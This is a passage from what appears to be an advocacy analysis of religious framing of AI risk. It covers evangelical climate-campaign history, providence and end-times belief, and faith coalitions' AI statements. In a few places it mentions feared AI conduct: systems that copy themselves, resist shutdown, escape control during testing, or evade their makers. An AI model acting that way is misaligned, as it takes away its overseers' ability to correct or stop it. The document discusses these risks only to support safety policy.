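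Belief in human uniqueness also gives Christians a reason to care about extinction that some secular thinkers lack. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of people's reasoning about AI risk, records one speaker's view that extinction through AI would be less bad, cosmically, than biological extinction. The speaker presumably thinks that intelligent machines would carry on after us. A Christian who believes that only humans bear God's image can answer that no machine could take their place.

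### Providence as a reason for calm

"God is in control" was among the most common reasons believers gave for not worrying about the climate. In the Pew Research Center's 2022 survey, 29 percent of evangelicals gave this reason, according to Good Faith Media's *Political Affiliation More Influential Than Religion on Environmental Views*. That is about three-quarters of the evangelicals who considered climate change not too serious or not a problem. Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman from Michigan, told a town hall meeting in 2017 that if there is a real problem, God "can take care of it."

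*Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, the researchers' own account of their study, offers evidence that believing God controls the Earth's future affects people's concern. In a survey of more than 5,300 Americans, those who agreed more strongly that God would never let people destroy the Earth were less inclined to see climate change as a crisis, even after adjusting for politics and other religious characteristics. The researchers then ran an experiment with more than 3,300 adults. Some read an invented article reporting that religious scholars agree God controls the Earth's future and humans do not, others read one reporting the opposite, and a control group read nothing.

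People who read an article saying that God was in control were less likely to call climate change a major problem, or to want policies against it, than those who read one saying that humans were. They were even less likely to request information from the government's climate scientists. The article about human control had the stronger effect, so the gap came more from readers it alarmed than from readers the other article calmed. A pastor who stresses human responsibility may therefore raise concern about climate change more than one who stresses providence lowers it.

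Campaigners need to reword that message for AI. They can say that humans are responsible for AI's future, but not that humans control it, because the campaigners fear that humans are about to lose control.

Joseph Mattera applied the providence argument to AI in *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026). He writes that God alone has ultimate jurisdiction over humanity and stepped in at Babel when human rebellion threatened his purposes. He also cites Jesus's promise that the days of tribulation would be "cut short" so that some people would survive. He concludes that history will end with Christ, not with "humanity being exterminated by its machines."

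Someone who accepts all of this has reason to doubt that AI will cause extinction, but not that it could cause a catastrophe. Mattera himself says humanity can still cause "enormous devastation," and gives nuclear weapons as an example. Christians believe that God was in control during the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people. If AI killed a third of the people alive today, more than 2.5 billion would die, and God's promises about history would still hold.

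A campaigner speaking to such an audience should probably talk about mass death rather than extinction. Mattera's essay even contains a good argument for restraint in AI development. He writes that no corporation, government or scientist has "the moral authority to determine whether the human race should continue to exist." If so, a company that knowingly takes a 5 percent chance with everyone's lives is claiming an authority that belongs to God, even if God would prevent the worst.

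The 2019 statement offers reassurance about AI but still holds the people who build it accountable. In the closing article, the leaders wrote that "we do not fear what is to come" because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. In the third article, they denied that humans can or should cede their moral responsibilities to any AI that will ever exist, and said that God will judge people for what their tools do. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, thought the statement was strong in theology and theory but weaker on practical issues.

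In 2019 the ERLC described general AI, which could do many or all of the intellectual tasks a human can, as something that "does not currently exist," so the calm of the closing article was easier to maintain then than it is now. Russell Moore, who led the ERLC at the time, was already less calm and said that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI. Seven years later he was urging Christians to believe the AI companies' warnings. In 2023 Southern Baptist delegates passed a resolution asking government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care. Neither Moore nor the delegates had to give up their belief in providence to take these positions.

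Most believers trust God and still take ordinary precautions, such as locking their doors, vaccinating their children and paying for an army. A churchgoer who says that God will handle AI, but wouldn't say the same about a burglar, probably doubts that AI is dangerous. In that case a better theological argument won't help much, and the campaigner has to go back to the evidence of the risk.

### The end times and climate change

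*End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (Barker and Bearce 2013) makes the best-known case that end-times belief obstructs climate policy. Barker and Bearce argue that people who expect Jesus to return have a shorter time horizon. Someone who expects the world to end before 2150 has no reason to pay now for benefits that would arrive then. In their survey, 56 percent of Americans and about three-quarters of Republicans believed that Jesus would return someday. After adjusting for other factors, they found that this belief reduced by more than 12 percent the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act on global warming.

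In *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* (Religion & Liberty Online), Joe Carter objected that the Second Coming is in the Nicene Creed, so asking people whether they believe in it identifies nearly every orthodox Christian. He is right that the question is a poor measure of a short time horizon, since people can believe Jesus will return without expecting it soon. In the survey Djupe and Burge used, only 13 percent expected the end of the world in their lifetime. That belief predicted opposition to climate action by itself, but the effect disappeared once they controlled for other religious beliefs.

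Robin Veldman, a scholar who spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians about climate change and the end times, raised a different problem in *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* (Religion Dispatches). Barker and Bearce had asked whether global warming "requires immediate government action" to prevent catastrophic loss of life, and people could say no because they doubted the warming, distrusted the government or disliked the word "catastrophic."

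Veldman found some fatalism. In a small-town Pentecostal church where the pastor preached that the last days had come, a woman named Julie said that dying polar bears were "just a part of the world coming to an end like it's supposed to." But most of the people Veldman met believed Jesus would return and didn't think it would be soon. They had bank accounts, sent their children to college, and rejected the idea that the end times excused inaction. Veldman concluded that end-times belief probably contributes only modestly to indifference about the climate.

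The Pew Research Center's 2022 survey supports Veldman. It found only "a modest relationship" between end-times belief and climate concern, as quoted in Charisma News. According to Baptist News Global, 76 percent of Black Protestants believed humanity is living in the end times, compared with 63 percent of evangelicals. Yet Black Protestants are far more concerned about climate change than evangelicals. End-times belief therefore doesn't prevent concern, though it may add to other reasons for doubt.

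Veldman also found, more importantly for AI, that participants in all nine of her focus groups thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse. They rejected this prediction because they believed that the Bible, not science, foretells how the world will end. A secular warning of human extinction from AI comes much closer to a prediction of apocalypse than anything most climate scientists have said, so conservative Christians may hear it as a rival to biblical prophecy.

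### AI as prophecy

Some preachers have instead fitted AI into the prophecy they already believe. Hutchinson began his sermon with the Book of Revelation because members of his church of about 150 kept asking about AI. He told Higgins that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy. The Christian broadcaster CBN News made the same connection in the title of *Tech Chaos and the End Times* (2026), which presents a combat veteran's warning about dependence on AI.

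Barker and Bearce's time-horizon argument is much weaker when applied to AI risk. Most of the damage from climate change lies decades ahead, but some AI researchers fear a catastrophe within ten years. Only someone who expects Jesus to return very soon could dismiss that as too distant to matter.

Fatalism is the bigger danger. Hutchinson said that the more people hear others projecting doom, the more they conclude that "the preacher must have been right." To them, a frightening report about AI confirms the Bible, and they may feel no need to stop what they see as prophecy coming true. Djupe and Burge found a hint of this in data on climate attitudes, where end-times belief reduced support for government action only among people who thought the weather was becoming more extreme. The effect was very small, but if attitudes to AI follow the same pattern, some believers will become less willing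 to act as they become more alarmed.

Peter Thiel, a technology investor and a Christian, has used Revelation to argue against people who warn about AI. In lectures in San Francisco in the fall of 2025, he argued that the Antichrist, the false ruler whom many Christians expect before the end of the world, could come to power by exploiting fear of technology. In his account, people who fear extinction would accept a world government strong enough to halt dangerous science, and whoever promised them peace and safety would rule everyone. Thiel gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as examples of such a figure.

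The argument is a counter-frame, meaning that it uses the audience's own beliefs to reach the opposite conclusion, much as Beisner used concern for the poor. It could find people ready to accept it. One woman Veldman interviewed thought the government tried to make people afraid so that they would want someone to trust, and her husband added, "And that would be the government."

Thiel has a point that a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need enforcement, and that governments can abuse emergency powers. But countries have inspected one another's nuclear weapons without forming a world government, and inspectors might monitor large data centers in a similar way. The prophecy fits unrestrained AI at least as well as it fits a ban. In Revelation, nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast, and a ruler with superintelligent surveillance could easily enforce this. Thiel's large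 investments in technology companies are a reason to examine his argument carefully, but not to assume it is wrong.

Answering him in kind, by telling evangelicals that AI is the beast, would probably backfire. Many Christians have seen predictions of the end fail, and some have watched the people who made them become something like a cult. They would be especially wary of a secular organization that quoted Revelation without believing it, and they would be right to call that manipulation. It could also lose the campaign support outside the church, since *Why They Disagree* records the objection that talk of AI doom already resembles a new religion.

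Hutchinson's congregation was asking about AI before he preached on it. A campaigner could help a pastor like him by explaining what AI systems can do, what experts disagree about and what the government could require of AI companies. The campaigner could leave the interpretation of Revelation to the pastor.

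## Why the Evangelical Climate Initiative collapsed

The organizers of the Evangelical Climate Initiative recruited college presidents, heads of relief agencies and megachurch pastors, and expected ordinary churchgoers to follow. They spent little time on pastors of small churches like Hutchinson's. The Initiative never formally disbanded, but it lost most of its political influence within about three years. The kind of climate law it had called for failed in the Senate in 2010.

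### Foundation money and a plan to start with leaders

Bean and Teles trace the strategy to a fight over the Endangered Species Act in 1996, when Calvin DeWitt called the law "the Noah's ark of our day." A handful of evangelicals drew enormous publicity, and many people credited them with helping to save the law, although Congress mostly voted along the usual lines. Foundations and environmental groups concluded that a few conservative Christians with a moral argument could help pass laws. But endangered species had never provoked the kind of organized opposition that climate change would.

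By 2006 environmental groups were preparing to push a national limit on carbon emissions through Congress after the 2008 election. They expected to lose the votes of Democrats from coal states and needed Republican votes to replace them. The Hewlett Foundation and the Energy Foundation had therefore been paying the Evangelical Environmental Network to do more on climate. Michael Northrop of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund recalled that funders were also working with scientists, mayors, governors and businesses. According to Bean and Teles, in practice this meant getting little more than public statements from each group.

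Jim Ball planned to use the trust that national evangelical organizations already had with their members. The Network gave partners such as World Vision and Habitat for Humanity $5,000 to $10,000 each to put a senior staff member in charge of creation care. In 1999 it paid for a conference with the National Association of Evangelicals but had to keep its name off the list of sponsors because the subject was too controversial. By June 2004 the association and Christianity Today were willing to co-host a retreat at Sandy Cove, Maryland, where leaders promised to seek a consensus statement on climate change within a year. The statement took more than a year and never represented a consensus.

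A poll that the Network commissioned in October 2005 should have worried the organizers. Christianity Today reported that about 750 of the 1,000 evangelical and born-again Protestants surveyed supported causes such as reducing global warming, but only about 250 did so strongly. Ball was encouraged and told the magazine that once evangelicals accepted the problem was real, "the other numbers are going to shoot right up."

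### The launch and Cizik's missing name

The Initiative presented its statement at the National Press Club in Washington on February 8, 2006. The 86 signers included both Rick Warren and the national commander of the Salvation Army. *My 2012 ‘Climate Book of the Year’* (Hulme, 2026) counts the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges among them. In an interview for *Is God Green?* (Psaros, 2006), DeWitt said the organizers had deliberately left out the evangelical scientists who usually spoke on the subject, so that nobody could turn the launch into an argument about science. A $500,000 grant paid for advertisements in The New York Times and on Fox News and Christian radio. McCammack (2007) wrote in *Hot Damned America* that the change among evangelicals "perhaps represents America's greatest hope for instituting climate change legislation."

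Richard Cizik had signed the statement but took his name off before the launch because opponents had already organized. Calvin Beisner and other conservatives had objected to creation care for years, and in 2000 the Acton Institute, a free-market religious think tank, gathered 1,500 signatures for their Cornwall Declaration. In the fall of 2005, when word spread that the association's leaders were involved in a climate statement, Beisner started the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, which later became the Cornwall Alliance. The Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow, a conservative group that fights environmental regulation, helped him set it up.

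In January 2006 the Alliance sent the association a letter from 22 leaders, including James Dobson of Focus on the Family, Charles Colson of Prison Fellowship and Richard Land of the Southern Baptist policy office. The leaders asked the association not to take an official position on climate change, because evangelicals disagreed about it. Supporters of the letter also called the heads of member denominations. Ball and Cizik both said the association had never planned to adopt the statement. Some of the people Psaros interviewed suspected that the Alliance had leaked the letter to The Washington Post to take credit for preventing an adoption that was never planned.

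Cizik said he withdrew his name to show "an accommodating spirit" toward people who did not yet accept the science. Thirty-four members of the association's board or executive committee signed despite the letter. But opponents had learned that a letter and some phone calls could sway the Initiative's most useful ally. The Alliance also wrote an open letter to the signers, which the U.S. Senate later printed in the record of its 2007 hearing.

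### From Dobson's letter to the Senate's failure

Dobson told his radio audience in May 2006 that taking up the environment would divide evangelicals and destroy the American economy. The following March, he and 24 others wrote to the association's board, asking it to restrain Cizik or encourage him to resign. None of the 25 belonged to the association, as Alumkal (2017) notes in *Seeing Red over Green Evangelicals*. They complained that Cizik was shifting attention away from abortion, marriage and sexual morality, and that he was willing to discuss population control. The board ignored the letter and reaffirmed its broad agenda.

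Cizik kept his job for another 21 months, then lost it in December 2008 after telling National Public Radio that his views were "shifting" and that he supported civil unions for same-sex couples. Bean and Teles's chronology gives civil unions as the immediate cause, though the introduction to their report could leave a reader thinking that he was forced out over climate change. The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Evangelical-Environmental Alliance?* reports that both Cizik and his critics traced his fall back to his environmental work. That is plausible, since a lobbyist with fewer enemies might have survived one radio interview. Still, the board had refused to remove him over climate, so his departure is weaker evidence of a climate backlash than it first appears.

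Southern Baptists had a similar dispute in March 2008. Jonathan Merritt, a young writer, organized a declaration whose signers admitted they had been "too timid" about climate change, and several past and present leaders of the convention signed it. Merritt recalls that just before the launch, a staff member of the policy office passed on a warning from Land that if Merritt went ahead, Land would "release the full power of the arsenal of his email contact list" to challenge his right to speak for Southern Baptists. Merritt published the declaration anyway. His account of the warning is secondhand and from memory, but it fits the pattern.

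In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill with eight Republican votes. That October Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, joined the Democrat John Kerry in calling for a Senate bill. By the summer of 2010 Graham said the science no longer persuaded him, and the bill had failed by July. Bean and Teles infer that party pressure changed his mind, but they admit they do not know what happened behind the scenes and offer no direct evidence that religious leaders played a part.

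Beisner, meanwhile, had become much harsher. In the 1990s he called himself a "friendly critic" of evangelical environmentalists and praised their orthodoxy. In June 2010 his Alliance released *Resisting the Green Dragon*, a twelve-part DVD series for churches, with help from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The speakers, who included Land, described environmentalism as a false religion whose followers hate humanity and want a world government. Alumkal argues that the Alliance had failed to win over centrist leaders and was now appealing directly to churchgoers. The series came out only a month before the Senate bill died, so it can't have contributed much to the bill's failure.

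### Evangelicals as an anchor group

Bean and Teles attribute the attacks to evangelicals' place in the Republican Party. They call evangelicals an anchor group, the political scientist Daniel Schlozman's term for a constituency tied so closely to a party that it has enormous influence there. In return, the party's other constituencies expect it to respect their interests and to discipline any of its members who threaten them. Those constituencies included coal and oil companies. A limit on carbon would have cost these companies a great deal of money, and it challenged the belief in free markets that held the coalition together.

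Barrett Duke, who directed policy at Land's office, provides the best evidence for this account. He went to Sandy Cove in 2004 with an open mind and heard John Houghton speak. Duke recalled his reaction when people cited Houghton's faith as a reason to believe him: "Because he's an evangelical I'm just supposed to believe him?" He later heard Beisner at a Heritage event and came to doubt the science, but he told Bean and Teles that the remedy troubled him more. He thought that even if Houghton was right, the solution would cost trillions of dollars, eliminate millions of jobs, and only slow the warming.

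Economic conservatives also complained to Duke about Cizik in 2004 and 2005, at Heritage and at a regular lunch for conservative groups. Duke said they worried more about Cizik's position than religious conservatives did. Rivalry was also a factor. When Vanity Fair featured Cizik in its May 2006 issue, Duke objected that Cizik was being treated as the leading evangelical in Washington on a question evangelicals had not settled. Duke remembers the article as the last straw, but Land had signed the January letter months earlier, so their office was already working against a climate statement. This suggests that the earlier complaints from economic conservatives mattered more than Duke's account implies.

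Pressure from allies might have failed if the signers had been able to count on their churches, because Dobson would then have risked losing some of his own following by attacking them. But none of the megachurch pastors who signed the statement publicly criticized him for going after Cizik. In Bean and Teles's terms, the Initiative had enough "convening power" to gather famous names but lacked "mobilized power", a base that would fight for a climate law. They contrast this with criminal justice reform, where evangelical leaders know that thousands of prison volunteers will stand behind them. However, no major Republican constituency opposed that reform, so those leaders may have been safe either because of the volunteers or because nobody powerful wanted to attack them.

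Ball wanted a grassroots movement. He estimated that connecting churches to a policy fight would take three to five years, but said foundations preferred to pay for advertisements about a particular bill. Ball has an obvious interest in blaming the funders, but Northrop, who was one of them, largely agreed, calling the effort "much more of a tactical play than it was an institutional play." Hewlett also paid for the project that produced Bean and Teles's study, which criticizes the kind of grants Hewlett made.

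### What the signers and their churches had agreed to

Katharine Wilkinson interviewed many of the people involved for her Oxford doctorate on the Initiative, and Bean and Teles quote several of them. John Phelan, who led a seminary in Chicago, said he had signed the document and read the mailings but had "not been heavily involved." Ball wanted Duane Litfin, the president of Wheaton College, to take an active role, but Litfin considered running the college his main responsibility. Andy Crouch of Christianity Today described himself as "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures." Another source told Wilkinson that the funders had hoped for a new army of zealots and got a handful.

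Churchgoers knew even less about the Initiative's statement. Wilkinson also held focus groups with them in 2007, a year after it came out, and in Christianity Today's *Did Evangelicals Change the Climate Change Conversation?* (2012) she agreed that many were discussing it for the first time, though they were familiar with the idea of creation care. She said the Initiative had concentrated on Capitol Hill and the media.

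Joel Hunter distributed 20,000 creation care pamphlets to pastors around the country, and parishioners at Northland, his church in Florida, went through the church's garbage to see how much it threw away. Yet even there, the assistant pastor in charge of creation care avoided the subject of climate change for fear of putting members off. If Hunter had defended a carbon law against Dobson, he would have been arguing with much of his own congregation as well.

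Most pastors could avoid the climate dispute by working on a less contested cause. Peter Illyn, an evangelical pastor who organized young Christians on the environment, said that conservative critics could succeed without winning the argument, because "they just have to create a debate." A busy pastor who hears two Christians disagree about atmospheric studies will turn to a project like digging a well in Africa instead.

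A small campaign in Georgia went better. Georgia Interfaith Power and Light offered Southern Baptist churches free help lowering their energy bills, which they already wanted to do. It carried out energy audits, taught members to save money at home, and gave them the phone number of their local electric cooperative at the end of the class. Lay leaders from five churches called to oppose three proposed coal plants. According to Bean and Teles, developers dropped two of them partly as a result. The organizers never asked anyone to take a position on climate change, which probably explains why the campaign worked and why it would be hard to repeat with a bill in Congress.

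### Other explanations

The New Republic blames the recession and the Tea Party, the conservative movement that arose against President Obama, but both came too late to explain the Initiative's first defeats. Hunter said the downturn left his members too distracted to listen. Tea Party candidates advertised their doubts about climate science in the 2010 primaries, and Republicans who had voted for cap and trade renounced their votes. But Cizik had withdrawn his name in early 2006, before the recession began at the end of 2007 and the Tea Party appeared in 2009. Evangelical belief in warming had also fallen in Pew's surveys by 2008, before the Tea Party existed.

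These events do help explain why conservatives' belief in global warming later declined. Before the debate over climate legislation, about half of self-described conservatives believed global warming was already occurring, according to a study that Bean and Teles cite. By 2010, only 30 percent did. The broadcaster Pat Robertson appeared in a climate advertisement in 2008 but was denying the problem by 2012. Researchers could separate the effect of the religious campaign against creation care from that of the political campaign by comparing evangelical Republicans with other Republicans over those years. If both groups changed their minds at the same rate, the religious campaign added little.

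Fossil-fuel money is a popular explanation for the collapse, and Mitch Hescox partly blames it. Alumkal cites a report that the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow received at least $542,000 from ExxonMobil. But the committee and the Alliance are different organizations, and the Initiative had half a million dollars of its own for advertising. Bean rejected the idea that money from the Koch brothers, the conservative industrialists, had overwhelmed the campaign. At the launch of the study, she said that Beisner taught full time for most of the period and was "doing this as a hobby," a remark he himself quotes. Money probably mattered more between 2007 and 2010, when conservative groups paid for a national campaign against climate legislation. Yearly spending figures for each side would show whether the money arrived before or after the signers went quiet.

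Beisner thinks his side had better arguments. In *Why Haven't Evangelicals Joined Liberals on Climate Change?*, he writes that the campaigners offered conclusions and famous names and asked people to trust them, while he gathered scholars who documented their case. He has a point about the Initiative's methods, since DeWitt chose to keep the scientists out of sight. But Beisner's scholars were wrong about how much of the warming people cause, and there is little sign that most pastors weighed the evidence. Evangelical Democrats could have read the same papers, yet they worry about climate change far more than evangelical Republicans do. A fair test would give both sides' documents to evangelicals of each party and see who changed their minds.

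He also denies that he was protecting the Republican coalition, writing, "I hated party politics then, as I do now." There is no need to doubt him, because the economic conservatives who gave him a platform could have had their own reasons for doing so.

Some historians of the movement think the opposition began earlier. Psaros finished her thesis in May 2006, before the Initiative's outcome was known, and found that many evangelicals saw environmentalism as liberal and un-Christian. She traces this view to the 1980s. James Watt, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, told senators he did not know how many generations there would be before the Lord returned. When environmentalists ridiculed him, he said he was being persecuted for his faith, and the Christian right took up the grievance.

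If Psaros is right, the Initiative met existing hostility, which counts against Bean and Teles's suggestion that the campaign backfired by making climate skepticism part of evangelical identity. But the hostility was not fixed, since Land edited a book on creation care in 1992 and Duke was free to explore the subject as late as 2004. Someone could test for a backfire by comparing what evangelical leaders and magazines wrote about climate before and after 2006, and checking whether secular conservatives changed in the same way.

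Bean and Teles best explain the years up to 2008, because the pressure from allies and the silence of the signers both came at the right time. The Tea Party and the recession probably mattered more to the defeat in the Senate than anything evangelicals did.

### What survived

The Initiative kept most of its signers. About ten more leaders had signed by late May 2006, the total passed 100 within a year, and by 2020 the Evangelical Climate Initiative's *An Evangelical Call To Action* claimed more than 300. Bean and Teles write that the attacks made it harder to recruit signers. They may be right, but leaders evidently kept signing long after members of Congress had stopped worrying about the statement.

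The institutions lasted too. Alumkal concludes that creation care became firmly established among centrist evangelical leaders, who then largely failed to pass it on to their members. The National Association of Evangelicals kept supporting climate work after Cizik left, and published its report on climate and poverty in 2022. Psaros noticed that even the critics of 2006 accepted a Christian duty to care for creation. They objected only to the policy. Wilkinson told Christianity Today that drafting the statement had built a network among people in relief work, colleges, the media and large churches.

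Some later organizers were more patient. From the late 1990s, Illyn brought students from Christian colleges to Washington during spring break, trained them and sent them to meet their legislators. The Network's youth group, Young Evangelicals for Climate Action, started afterward. Wilkinson expected young people to drive the movement, and a glum Hunter told The New Republic he was pinning his hopes on them.

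Bean and Teles warned in 2015 that work in colleges and congregations would not change votes in Congress for a decade or more. That decade has passed, and polls show no rise in the share of evangelicals who blame human activity for warming. Hulme, who examined Wilkinson's thesis in 2010, writes that her optimism "has not worn well." But Elliott (2025), in a master's project at Duke University, argues that the climate movement has still largely overlooked American Christians, so the slower approach may not have had enough money or time for a fair test.

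### Conditions under which a similar campaign might hold

These conditions come mostly from one failed campaign, and nobody has tested them together.

- **The campaign can survive a fight with the audience's political allies.** Economic conservatives were complaining about Cizik before the Initiative had even launched. A campaign to limit AI would face the same problem to the extent that Republican leaders depend on technology companies.
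- **Churchgoers know about the demand before their leaders announce it.** Wilkinson's focus groups had barely heard of the statement a year later, and at Northland the staff avoided the subject.
- **Signers agree in advance to defend one another.** Dobson attacked Cizik for months, and no prominent signer answered him.
- **Funders commit for several years, whatever happens to the current bill.** Ball thought he needed three to five years to connect churches to a policy fight, and few foundations would pay for that.
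- **Campaigners have a remedy their audience can accept.** Duke asked what the solution was and disliked the answer more than he doubted the science. The Georgia churches were asked only to make a phone call about a local power plant.
- **The campaign does not depend on one person.** Cizik was its most valuable ally in Washington, and he lost his position over a remark about civil unions.

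## The religious coalitions now working on AI

American religious leaders who want limits on AI have mostly worked as the Evangelical Climate Initiative did, by putting well-known names on public statements. But their biggest fight in Congress has been to stop a measure, which is much easier than passing one, and they had plenty of help from both parties.

### Letters to the president and Congress

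Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore wrote to President Trump in May 2025, objecting to machines that nobody can control. Their letter was an early religious statement about catastrophic AI risk, but they weakened their case by endorsing the AI race. Perrigo quotes them telling Trump, "There is no alternative. We must win," though not "at any cost." A country that must win can't stop short of a dangerous system while its rival keeps going, and they did not say what cost would be too high. Their concrete request was that Trump consider convening an ethical council.

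A month later the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to congressional leaders about preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. Republicans wanted their budget bill to include a moratorium on state AI regulation, and states that kept regulating would have lost federal broadband money. The signers included Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and an imam at Duke University. They wanted Congress to shield children from predatory websites and apps, stop people from using AI to make pornographic images of others without consent, defend workers from opaque algorithms, and leave states free to write their own AI laws. Except for the demand about state laws, which could serve almost any purpose, these demands all concern everyday AI harms.

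The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). Faith leaders deserve only a little of the credit. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, listed 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers among the other opponents.

Republican leaders tried again that November, this time through the annual defense bill. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) quotes Trump calling for "one Federal Standard" because state rules threatened growth. On November 24, 43 faith leaders sent Congress a letter that reused much of the June text, including all four demands. The signers were now a much broader group that included nearly 20 rabbis and the founder of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group. MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI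 Law Preemption* cites a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, in which Americans opposed adding preemption to the defense bill by 3 to 1.

Congress left preemption out. Trump responded in December with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a federal law to override many of them, but said it should spare state rules on child safety. A bill like that would give the faith leaders much of what they wanted for children while removing state rules for the most powerful AI systems. The four demands don't mention catastrophic AI risk, so leaders who care about it would need to raise it before such a bill came up.

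The fight over state AI laws continued in late 2026. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding these laws for three years, and a safety group complained that their draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At the end of November a privacy group was still contesting every federal attempt to override them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the varied state laws to remain after the Democratic gains in the midterm elections, but thinks those gains could bring a federal standard.

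### Demands about superintelligence

Christian and Jewish leaders went much further at a meeting in Rome in October 2025. Kim, Johnnie Moore, and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition signed the joint statement. So did two conservative Catholic scholars, Ryan Anderson and Carter Snead, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). Most of the statement concerns five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. But near the end it sets a "collective moral red line," quoted in Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*: "we must not develop superintelligence until we agree it is safe, controllable," and wanted by the public.

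That is a clear demand about catastrophic AI risk from the head of the largest evangelical association, but it has not been prominent in the follow-up. When participants met again in Athens in May 2026, they reaffirmed the statement and launched Moral Compass, a program to bring religious and technical people together, train leaders, and measure how well AI systems fit religious values. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* lists the five principles but does not mention superintelligence. In an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), an evangelical participant likewise describes the five principles as the moral framework agreed in Rome.

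Some participants had other priorities from the start. Tyler Deaton, whose American Security Foundation sponsored the Rome meeting, called AI the greatest current threat to religious freedom, according to Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025). Gerrit Gong, an apostle of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, proposed testing whether AI systems portray believers accurately, according to the church's *Elder Gong Invites Faith and Ethics Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Models*. These are fair concerns, but correcting everything a chatbot gets wrong about Mormonism would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

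In March 2026 Kim, Johnnie Moore, Anderson and the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Other endorsers included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and several labor unions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. It would also require off-switches and ban systems designed so that they can copy themselves or resist shutdown. But it has 33 provisions, including others on children, monopolies and data privacy, and an endorser could have signed because of almost any of them.

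The most specific demand came two months later from Humans First, a conservative group. In it, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to order mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before companies release them. Around three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes their concern about systems that could help someone design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. Approval before release would do less to prevent loss of control than to prevent these misuses, since a system could escape while its makers were testing it.

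### What denominations have adopted

Denominations have been more cautious than these coalitions. Delegates of the Alabama Baptist state convention adopted a resolution on AI in November 2026 (The Alabama Baptist, *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions*, 2026). Yaffee (*‘No machine bears the image of God’*, 2026) describes the resolution as a reminder that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God or the Bible. In June, Southern Baptist leaders had issued a national statement to guide pastors in using AI (Waggoner, *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings with AI in Christian Ministry*, 2026).

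The Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders that month about what Pope Leo's encyclical implies for AI policy (Desciak, *Jesuits to Congress*, 2026). In December, more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders opposed giving AI the legal status of a person, according to WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026). Personhood has some bearing on control of AI, because if courts treated an AI system as a person, its owners might need a legal reason to switch it off.

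| Date | Who | Main demand or message | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore | No smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control | Catastrophic |
| June and November 2025 | Interfaith coalitions | No federal override of state AI laws | Everyday |
| October 2025 | Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome | Five principles, and no superintelligence until it is safe | Both |
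| March 2026 | Kim, Johnnie Moore and many secular allies | 33 provisions, including a ban on superintelligence for now | Both |
| May 2026 | Humans First and about three dozen church leaders | Government approval of powerful systems before release | Mostly catastrophic |
| June 2026 | Southern Baptist leaders | Guidance for pastors on using AI | Everyday |
| November 2026 | Alabama Baptists | AI is a tool that does not supersede faith | Everyday |
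| December 2026 | More than 200 religious leaders | No legal personhood for AI | Mostly everyday |

So far, the religious coalitions have succeeded only on the question of state laws. None has yet won a binding limit on the development of dangerous AI.

### Money from the Future of Life Institute

Much of the money and staff time behind religious work on catastrophic AI risk comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a secular nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. FLI was involved with the Rodriguez and Moore letter from the start. Perrigo reports that FLI representatives gave the letter to journalists. Moore launched it at an event where he shared a panel with FLI's president, Max Tegmark. FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* describes a gathering of Latter-day Saint leaders and scholars in Salt Lake City and a two-day meeting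 in Nairobi, where the All Africa Conference of Churches brought together 25 bishops and archbishops with FLI's support. In September 2025, Tegmark was among those who asked Pope Leo for a ban on superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then set up a grant program for religious projects. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered $30,000 to $300,000 per project, up to $1.5 million in all. Decisions were due in May 2026, and the page later listed 16 winners. If FLI spent the full amount, the average grant was about $94,000. The winners include the Gospel Coalition (a large evangelical website), Wheaton College, the Catholic magazine New Polity, a Latter-day Saint conference, an African project for Christian and Muslim leaders, and a network of about 350 churches from more than 120 countries.

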